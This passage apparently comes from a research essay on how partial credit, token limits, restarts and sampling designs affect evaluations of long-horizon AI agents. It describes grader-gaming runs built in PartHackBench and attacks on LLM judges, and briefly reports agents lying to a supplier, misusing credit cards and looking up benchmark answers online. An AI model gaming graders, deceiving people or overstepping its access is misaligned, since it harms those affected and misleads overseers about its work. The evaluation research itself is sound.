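On SWE-Milestone, Deng and colleagues found a much larger gap in partial scores. Agents scored above 80% when they started each goal from the project's official code, but no agent scored above 38.03% when it had to build on its own earlier code. On the scikit-learn project, Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. These numbers cannot give a horizon residual, because they are partial scores rather than success probabilities and nobody has multiplied them along the chains of dependent goals. They do show one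 way partial credit can diverge from completion. Agents kept implementing new features at a nearly steady rate, but they also kept breaking older ones. Most of the goals they fully resolved came early and depended on little else.

### What the residual cannot explain

A positive residual means that full runs do worse than the chosen prediction, but it doesn't identify the cause. The agent may have damaged the code, lost track of the goal or become distracted by a long history. The way the evaluator set up the comparison may also explain the gap.

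The step limit is an obvious possible cause of the residual. If each of four stages gets 50 steps when it starts from a checkpoint, but the full run gets only 50 in total, truncation alone can produce a large residual. Peng and colleagues recommend giving the staged runs and the full run equal total budgets where possible. A checkpoint can also make a stage easier by revealing where the bug is or how to divide up the work, which the agent would otherwise have to work out itself.

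Comparing each stage's success rate in full runs with its rate when started from a checkpoint shows where the shortfall appears. If the stages in the four-repair example contributed 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 to the residual, the third repair would be the natural one to investigate first, although it may be failing because of something the agent did during the first repair.

Finding the cause takes an experiment that changes one thing at a time, such as clearing the agent's history at fixed points while keeping the files the same. Peng and colleagues cite a software benchmark in which none of the 71 runs that used compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. This comparison doesn't show whether compaction caused the failures or whether runs that were already failing lasted long enough to need it.

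Two reasonable ways of dividing the task or building the checkpoints can give residuals with opposite signs. Peng and colleagues would then report the range and draw no conclusion. They found no published study that carried out their whole procedure, so it is still unclear how often the residual is large.

### Credit for progress that did not last

In the examples so far, we have assumed that credit reflects real progress. But an agent can earn credit for a milestone it later undoes, or for something that a person or another program did. This is hard to check because a run with a higher score may really have achieved more.

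*PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) solves this by comparing runs that end with the same progress. In each task, an agent must create, change or delete records until three to five conditions hold. The researchers take an honest partial run and have a model search for another run that would score higher. A separate program accepts the pair only if both runs end with the same conditions satisfied and the agent deserves credit for the same ones in both. Any difference in score is then an error by the evaluator.

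In one simple case, a task has three conditions. An honest run satisfies two of them, while another run satisfies all three and then undoes one. Both runs end with two conditions satisfied, but a grader that keeps the highest score reached gives the second run full marks.

The search found a matching pair for 15 of the 18 test tasks. Under the highest-score-reached rule, the second run in each pair scored 0.252 more on average, with a 95% interval from 0.154 to 0.351. Ten pairs differed by at least 0.25, and the other five didn't differ at all. Yang and colleagues also undid some of the progress in 14 honest runs. By definition, the highest-score rule didn't lower any of those runs' scores.

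Language models did better as judges but still made mistakes. On the same pairs, a DeepSeek judge gave the second run an average of 0.022 extra credit and detected 10 of the 14 reversals. A Gemini judge with its own checklist gave an average of 0.017 extra credit and detected 12. When the attacking model targeted each judge specifically, the extra credit rose to 0.069 for DeepSeek and 0.048 for Gemini.

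The fix is to score the state at the end of the run, and to give credit for a condition only if the agent was the last to change what it depends on. Scoring the final state removes the extra credit completely in these tests, but this was guaranteed because the scoring rule uses the same conditions as the matching program. There is less evidence for the rule about who made the last change. Only four test tasks were designed to need it, and it made no difference to the results. It matters more on tasks where other people or automated jobs change the same files. On the login task, for example, an agent shouldn't get credit for a security log that a scheduled job repaired.

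These were deliberate attacks on small artificial tasks, so they don't show how often ordinary agents get credit for lost progress. Li and colleagues found that 65 of 1,145 scored runs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 ended more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most were on games and puzzles, where a bad move can spoil earlier work. The problem therefore occurs without an attacker, but it doesn't seem common. McFadyen and colleagues' budget curves keep each run's best score, so they would still count the lost progress.

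When the harness cuts a run off, scoring the final state can give the agent less credit than it would have received a few steps earlier. This happens because an agent may have to take apart working code to finish a task, and the limit can fall before it has put the code back together. Yang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks define which conditions have to persist. Evaluators who grade at several points can also report the best and final scores separately to show how many runs this affects.

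### Restarting runs from a saved point

The most direct way to test whether partial credit predicts completion is to save a run when it reaches its limit, restart it from that point many times with a larger budget, and count how often it finishes. The harness has to restore the files and the conversation exactly. The continuations differ because the model's output is partly random.

In the five-stage example, an evaluator could save one of A's runs with 0.8 credit and one of B's with 0.4. If the evaluator continued each run 32 times, about three of A's continuations and 11 of B's would finish. The standard error of the difference in finishing rates would be about 10 percentage points, so the evaluator could be fairly confident that B's run had the better chance of finishing, despite having half the credit. The evaluator would need several runs of each agent to draw conclusions about the agents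 in general.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used restarts to find where failed runs went wrong. They had two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 100 steps. They restarted failed runs from points throughout their length, giving each continuation the steps that remained under that limit. They ran at least eight continuations from each regular checkpoint and up to 32 from points near a large fall in the success rate. For Qwen3.6-27B, they ran about 331 continuations per failed run.

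They define the decisive step as the one where the chance of success falls most. Its median position was 28% of the way through the run in the larger model's 47 failed runs and 27% in the smaller model's 60. For the larger model, the agent was usually reading or searching at the decisive step, which came at or before the first edit in 35 of the 47 runs. Success became very unlikely a median of six steps after the decisive step.

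Agents could therefore have earned plenty of credit after their runs had almost no chance of success, since an agent with the wrong diagnosis can still edit a file, write a test and submit a patch. This is an inference, because Shen and colleagues didn't measure milestone credit. They did test another judgment made by reading the log, by asking four models to mark the first mistake in each failed run, using instructions that Rahman and colleagues had developed. At 107 of the 162 steps marked in the larger model's runs, the chance of success had not fallen. Apparent progress in a log could likewise make no difference to the outcome.

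The exact position of the decisive step is less certain. In 30 of the larger model's 47 failures, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps, and no single step accounted for most of the loss. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure, it found the correct step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time.

The step limit also affects the result, because later restarts have fewer steps left. For ten runs of each model, Shen and colleagues repeated the restarts with the full 100 steps. The decisive step stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six of the larger model's ten runs, but it moved later in all ten of the smaller model's. More than half of the smaller model's continuations had run out of steps. The 27% figure therefore partly reflects the limit, and the 28% figure is better evidence that an early mistake caused the failure.

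Restarts work only when the evaluator can rebuild the original state. Shen and colleagues managed this for 70 of the 94 runs they tried with the larger model. They also restricted the study to tasks the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, which left only 21 of 150 tasks for that model. Their results may not apply to tasks an agent nearly always fails, where evaluators most want partial credit.

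Testing partial credit would take much less compute than tracing the whole run, because it requires restarting each run only from the point where it hit the limit. Twenty continuations from each of 30 truncated runs would total 600, about as many as Shen and colleagues used for two failed runs.

### Comparing early credit with later completion

Evaluators who can't restore saved states can run a batch of attempts with a large limit, grade each one when it reaches a smaller limit, and check whether early credit predicts later completion. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 already collects this data by running its grader every 30 minutes. Li and colleagues plot each run's score at 30 and 60 minutes against its final score. Of 693 runs, 267 gained more than 0.05 after the first half-hour, and 60 went on to pass. After the first hour, 181 gained more than 0.05, and 38 went on to pass.

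This check has to exclude runs that have already finished by the smaller limit. Suppose 30 of 100 runs have finished by then, and the other 70 all have a score of 0.4. If 20 of those 70 finish later, partial credit can't predict which ones, because it is the same for all 70. But across all 100 runs, the correlation between early score and eventual completion is still 0.65, entirely because of the 30 runs that had already finished.

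Pooling tasks of different difficulty can similarly make partial credit look more predictive than it is, because runs on easy tasks tend to have both more early credit and more completions. The evaluator should compare runs of the same agent on the same task, and separately check whether ranking agents by early credit gives the same order as ranking them by later completion. A measure can pass one check and fail the other. In the five-stage example, each agent's runs are more likely to finish the more stages they have passed, but early credit ranks the agents incorrectly.

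Early behavior can predict a run's outcome quite well if the evaluator calibrates the prediction against finished runs. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on more than 21,000 full runs from three benchmarks. The classifiers predict a run's result from hundreds of features, such as repeated commands and failing tests, and the run stops once the prediction is confident enough. On SWE-bench Verified, this method stopped about 35% of runs early, with 95% accuracy, and saved 26% of the steps. The resulting ranking of 16 agents had a correlation of 0.991 with the ranking from full runs, and the correlation was at least 0.959 on the other two benchmarks.

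This is encouraging, but the classifiers let uncertain runs continue, while partial credit has to score every run. The classifiers also predict the result at the benchmark's existing limit. If most of the training runs that reached that limit count as failures, the classifiers will learn to classify slow runs as failures too.

Other early signals are much weaker. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested whether five measures of a model's uncertainty could separate failing runs from successful ones. It scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that the measure ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. No measure averaged above 0.60 halfway through a run, and all were still below 0.70 at 90%. Asking the model how confident it was worked best, but this reached 0.85 only once the run was complete.

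If early credit passes the check, the evaluator can replace it with the share of similar runs that later finished. In the five-stage example, this would turn A's 0.8 at 40 minutes into 10% and B's 0.4 into 34%. Shi and colleagues always tested their classifiers on an agent left out of the training data, so this calibration can sometimes carry over to a new agent. But applying A's calibration to B would fail badly. None of A's runs with 0.4 credit at 40 minutes would still be on track, so an evaluator using A's data would estimate that B's runs had no chance of finishing.

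## Planning long and short runs, and reporting the result

An evaluator can check short runs against long ones without extending every run. Extending a random sample of the runs that reached the short limit is enough to estimate how the rest would have ended.

Continuing only a random sample of unfinished runs can save a lot of money, because the later hours of a run cost the most. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, Li and colleagues found that the first of the three hours accounted for 18% of spending and 58% of solutions, while the third accounted for 51% of spending and 21% of solutions. Spending per solution was $90 in the first hour and $708 in the third, although these figures ignore cache discounts, which would narrow the gap. A one-hour limit would have saved 82% of the money but lost 42% of the solutions. Continuing a random quarter of the unfinished runs after the first hour would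 have cost about 39% of the full amount.

In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers also report getting far less time to study new models, while the cost of compute has risen sharply.

### Two limits and a random sample

The evaluator runs every task up to a small limit and saves the state of each run that the harness stops there. The evaluator then continues a random sample of those runs up to a large limit.

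Suppose 200 runs with a limit of 2 million tokens give 60 solved tasks and 20 wrong submissions, and the other 120 runs reach the limit. The evaluator picks 30 of those 120 at random and continues them to 20 million tokens, and 12 succeed. That is 40% of the sample, so about 48 of the 120 would have succeeded. The estimated success rate within 20 million tokens is

(60 + 120 × 12/30) / 200 = 54%,

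compared with 30% at the small limit.

With *r* as the success rate in the sample, the standard error from continuing only 30 of the 120 runs is

(120/200) × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/30 × (1 − 30/120)),

or about 5 percentage points. The 200 runs are themselves a sample of what the agent might have done, which raises the total standard error to about 6 points. A 95% interval therefore runs from about 43% to 65%, well above the original 30%. The continued runs use at most 540 million extra tokens, whereas continuing all 120 could have used 2.16 billion.

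The two stages together use up to 940 million tokens. Using those tokens for about 73 runs straight to 20 million would give the same total standard error, 5.8 points. The best possible split, about 127 runs with half of the capped ones continued, would lower it only to 5.6. The two-stage design is useful mainly because the first stage covers all 200 tasks and quickly gives a score at 2 million tokens, with a standard error of 3 points. The evaluator can then decide whether the long runs are worth doing.

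The sample also has to be large enough to answer the question. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, sampling a quarter of the unfinished runs would give at most 19 per model, which is too few to rank models with similar scores.

### What can break the estimate

The calculation works only if the evaluator chooses which runs to continue at random. Suppose the evaluator continues the 30 runs with the most partial credit, and 21 succeed. Applying that success rate to all 120 would give an overall rate of 72%, but the other 90 runs had less partial credit and would probably have succeeded less often. The evaluator knows only that at least 81 of the 200 runs, or 40.5%, succeed.

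Unpromising runs can also recover. *Last Step Matters* looked for points where agents abandoned one line of search and tried another. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5. Up to the last switch, an agent's stated confidence correlated at less than 0.15 with whether it eventually answered correctly. Five steps later, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. An evaluator who drops runs that look hopeless would therefore drop some that were about to switch.

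Selective continuation can still be a good way to save money in ordinary use. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that continues a run only when the expected improvement is worth the cost. In replays of recorded runs, the rule saved about a third of the running time and, compared with full runs, lowered scores by 2.4% on one benchmark and 3.3% on another. An evaluator who used it would have to disclose that the reported scores were slightly too low.

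The harness also can't restore some kinds of state, such as a live website or a half-finished download. Shen and colleagues lost some of their runs because they couldn't rebuild the original state. If the lost runs are mostly on one kind of task, the restored runs are no longer a random sample.

Choosing at random which runs will be long before the runs start avoids this. The harness gives each run a one-in-four chance of being long and doesn't tell the agent which kind it is. It grades every run at 2 million tokens and lets the long ones continue. The harness never has to restore a stopped run, and there is no gap in which the provider could update the model.

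Telling agents about the first limit can also spoil the estimate. An agent that believes it has only 2 million tokens may submit a hasty answer. If that answer is wrong, the calculation treats it as a final failure, although the agent might have solved the task had it known it could continue. If the prompt mentions a limit, it should give the large one, and the evaluator should then state that the 2-million-token score comes from agents that expected to have more tokens.

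### Sampling more heavily from long tasks

A fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, as AISI found. Runs that hit the limit on short tasks have often got stuck, while those on long tasks may just need more tokens, so it makes sense to separate the two groups and sample them at different rates.

Suppose 60 of the 120 capped runs are on short tasks and 60 on long ones. The evaluator continues 10 of the short-task runs, of which one succeeds, and 20 of the long-task runs, of which 14 succeed. Each success has to count for as many runs as it represents:

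- On short tasks, one run in six continued, so the success counts for 6.
- On long tasks, one run in three continued, so the 14 successes count for 42.

The total is 48, and the estimate is again 54%. Without the weights, we would infer from 15 successes in 30 runs that half of all the capped runs would succeed, and the estimate would be 60%.

The standard error from sampling the capped runs falls from about 5 points to 3.6. Nearly all of the improvement comes from treating the groups separately, since continuing 15 runs from each group would give 3.7. The heavier sampling mainly improves the estimate for the long tasks, where the standard error falls from about 10 points to 8.

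The evaluator can also decide how many runs to continue as results come in. In a post on adaptive evaluation, AISI describes continuing to sample where uncertainty is still high and stopping once the estimate reaches a precision fixed in advance. With small samples, this method needs a minimum number of runs, because if the first five continued runs all fail, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and the evaluation would stop immediately.

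### Minimum informative budgets

The large limit also has to be high enough that the model's reach (the share of tasks it solves in at least two runs) has stopped rising. UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets that meet this condition. If a model's reach were 40% at 5 million tokens, 52% at 10 million, and 58% at both 20 and 40 million, its minimum informative budget would be about 20 million.

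In July 2026 the institute was still developing the definition. Reach depends on the number of runs as well as the budget, so the evaluator has to fix the number of runs before comparing budgets. For example, a model with a 10% chance of solving a task will solve it at least twice in 8% of batches of five runs, but in 61% of batches of 20. The average score can also keep rising after reach has levelled off, because the model solves the same tasks more reliably. A minimum informative budget would therefore show which tasks a model can do, but not necessarily how often it does them.

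Finding this budget requires the expensive runs that evaluators want to avoid, and the next model may need a different budget. On UK AISI's short cyber tasks, the latest models still gained from budgets above 100 million tokens. The two-stage design can help check whether a budget is large enough, but measuring reach requires at least two runs per task.

### Forecasting large budgets from small ones

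Many long runs would be unnecessary if lower-budget runs could reliably predict high-budget performance. UK AISI is developing methods for this, but in July it listed whether such prediction is possible as an open question. Studies published since then suggest that averages over many tasks are fairly predictable a short way ahead, but single runs are not.

Zheng and colleagues forecast average scores in ten categories of research and engineering tasks. They assume that the odds of the score, *score*/(1 − *score*), grow in proportion to the budget raised to a power κ, so each doubling of the budget multiplies the odds by 2^κ. They fitted this curve to the first 60% of the budget on one benchmark and the first 8 of 12 hours on the other. The typical error at later checkpoints was 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 when they assumed the score would not change and 2.5 when they fitted a separate curve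 to each model.

These forecasts extend the budget by at most two-thirds, while the example above extends it tenfold. A model that scores 30% with κ = 0.5 would reach about 36% with two-thirds more budget and 58% with ten times as much. If the true value of κ were 0.4 or 0.6, the first forecast would be off by about one point and the second by five or six. Two models with similar early scores can also have different values of κ. For example, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 started level in formal mathematics and then diverged.

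Extrapolating a straight line from the early points on a logarithmic scale is even riskier. In *When Agents Slow Down*, each tenfold increase in tokens raised scores less at the largest budgets, so a straight line fitted to the early gains would have overestimated the later scores.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, asked language models to forecast the progress of research agents from the first 5–20% of a run. Their skill score was 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than assuming the agent's current score would not change. For single runs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.11 and Claude Opus 5 scored −0.05, so neither improved on that assumption. Agents' progress tends to come in sudden jumps between long flat stretches, and the models often predicted gains that did not happen.

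Forecasts improved when the models saw the beginnings of all the runs on a task. Their skill at predicting the typical final score rose to about 0.33, although a simple statistical method did equally well. They were better at ranking tasks by how much scores would still improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking correlated at 0.72 with the true one. These forecasts aren't accurate enough to replace long runs, but they could help evaluators decide which tasks to sample more heavily. If the evaluator weights the results correctly, a poor forecast makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

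### Predicting the result of a single run

Some methods try to predict from a coding agent's early steps whether it will pass the final tests. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write criteria for each task, such as whether the agent had reproduced the bug or tested its edit, and to score unfinished runs against them. When the researchers used these scores to train an agent, they agreed with the final test results on which of two runs was better only about 60–65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

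Weak predictions can still help to choose between runs. When a version of the method chose among eight candidates per task from the model Nemotron 3 Ultra, the chosen candidates solved 67.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. A random choice would have solved 58.6% and a perfect one 76.2%. But these predictions would be a poor substitute for completion rates.

Predictors that stop only the runs they are confident about make fewer mistakes. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested one on two benchmarks of tool use. On the first, it stopped 45% of runs early, predicted the result correctly for 84% of those, and saved 20% of the steps. On the second, it stopped 37% of runs early, with 90% accuracy, and saved 16% of the steps. It therefore assigned the wrong result to about 7% of all runs on the first benchmark. If most of those errors went in the same direction, the success rate could be off by several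 percentage points.

The predictors that Shi and colleagues trained to stop runs early had the same trade-off. On SWE-bench Verified, lowering the required confidence from 0.95 to 0.75 increased the share of steps saved from 26% to 63%, but it also increased the average error in an agent's success rate from 1.1 to 4.1 percentage points.

The predictors were also less reliable with unfamiliar harnesses. On a command-line benchmark, when the training data contained no runs from the tested agent's harness, only 69% of success predictions were correct at the recommended setting, compared with 92% of failure predictions. Using only the failure predictions is safer, but the errors can only lower a score, because each one counts a success as a failure. In a test without the agent's own model in the training data, this lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 in the OpenHands harness by 4.6 points, while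 the average drop across all 37 agents was 2.0 points. Evaluators comparing strong agents should therefore continue a random sample of the runs predicted to fail and use the results to correct the scores.

All of these methods can predict results only at limits that earlier runs have already reached.

### When a short limit is enough

Short runs are fine for debugging because most broken graders, missing packages and badly formatted tool calls show up within a few steps. The test should still include a few long runs, since a slowly filling disk or a fault in compaction won't show up in short ones.

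Short runs can also reveal behavior that is known to appear early. Opus 5.5 lied to a supplier on day 6 of Andon Labs' simulated year, so a short simulation would be enough to test whether a new prompt stops that kind of lie, but not whether the agent stays honest for the rest of the year.

A short limit is also right when real use has the same limit. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a tight token budget distorts a score meant to measure an agent's general ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the benchmark explicitly measures one model with one harness and one budget, the score is accurate, though it may not apply to other settings.

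It is less clear whether capped runs are enough to compare two versions of an agent during development. Kirgis and colleagues note that small gains in efficiency can produce large differences in accuracy when timeouts interrupt runs. A new prompt that makes an agent slightly faster could therefore appear to make it much more capable. Continuing a sample of capped runs for both versions would show whether the gain remains at a larger budget.

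### What to report

The table shows how an evaluator could report the 200-run example, with a few invented details added, next to what Li and colleagues published for GPT-6 Astra on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Item | Worked example | Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and runs | 200 tasks, one run each | 77 tasks, one run each |
| Limit and unit | 2M tokens for all runs; 20M for 30 capped runs chosen at random; all input and output counted | 3 hours |
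| Did the agent know the limit? | No | Not stated in the main text |
| Stop reasons at the first limit | 60 correct, 20 wrong, 120 capped | No smaller first limit |
| Stop reasons at the final limit | Of 30 continued runs: 12 correct, 6 wrong, 12 capped | Across all 15 models, about 800 failed runs used the full 3 hours |
| Budget curve | 30% at 2M, 38% at 5M, 46% at 10M, 54% at 20M | Solutions and average score, by time and by step |
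| Slope at the limit | 27 points per tenfold increase, based on 4 late successes | Not given as a number |
| Completion rate | 54%, standard error 6 points | 42.9% with full marks; 48.1% with at least 0.95 |
| Average partial score | 0.70; unsolved runs averaged 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Longest run observed | 20M tokens, 260 steps | 3 hours |
| Cost | At most 940M tokens | $397 per task |

In the worked example, the slope shows that 54% is not a ceiling. Scaling up the 12 runs that reached the final limit gives 48 of the 200, so about a quarter of runs would still be unfinished at 20 million tokens. Longer runs might raise the score considerably. Reporting only the partial score of 0.70 would be misleading, because it is 16 points above the completion rate.

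Li and colleagues disclose most of what a reader needs, including how results change over time. The main omission is repeated runs. GPT-6 Astra reached the 0.95 threshold on 37 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 32, but with one run per task it is hard to tell how much of that difference is luck. They also report stop reasons incompletely, giving only the number of the 953 failed runs that used the full three hours.

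McFadyen and colleagues show how useful it can be to record why every run stopped. In their runs with feedback, a correct answer ended the run, so only runs that exhausted their tokens could have gained from a larger budget. These made up 13.2% of runs on TerminalBench and 5.0% on FrontierMath. An unlimited budget could therefore have added at most about 13 and 5 percentage points under that setup. Most of the other unsolved runs ended because the agent kept repeating itself, so improving the harness might help more than raising the token limit.

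They also specify that their limits count input, output and reasoning tokens but not the judge's tokens. They recommend comparing successive models at matched budgets over a wide range. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown likewise proposes replacing single scores with curves of performance against compute, and updating companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic use with large budgets.

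Evaluators can also publish the raw records. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks and shared the logs of all 21,730 runs. Other people can use logs to check for things the original evaluators didn't tabulate. When the team inspected its own logs, it found agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks and searching for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. Readers can also work out stop reasons and budget curves from logs if the harness recorded its limits and why each run ended.

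The whole project cost about $40,000, or less than $2 per run, compared with an average of $48 per run on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0. Even complete logs of such short, cheap runs are unlikely to show much about how agents behave after several hours of work.
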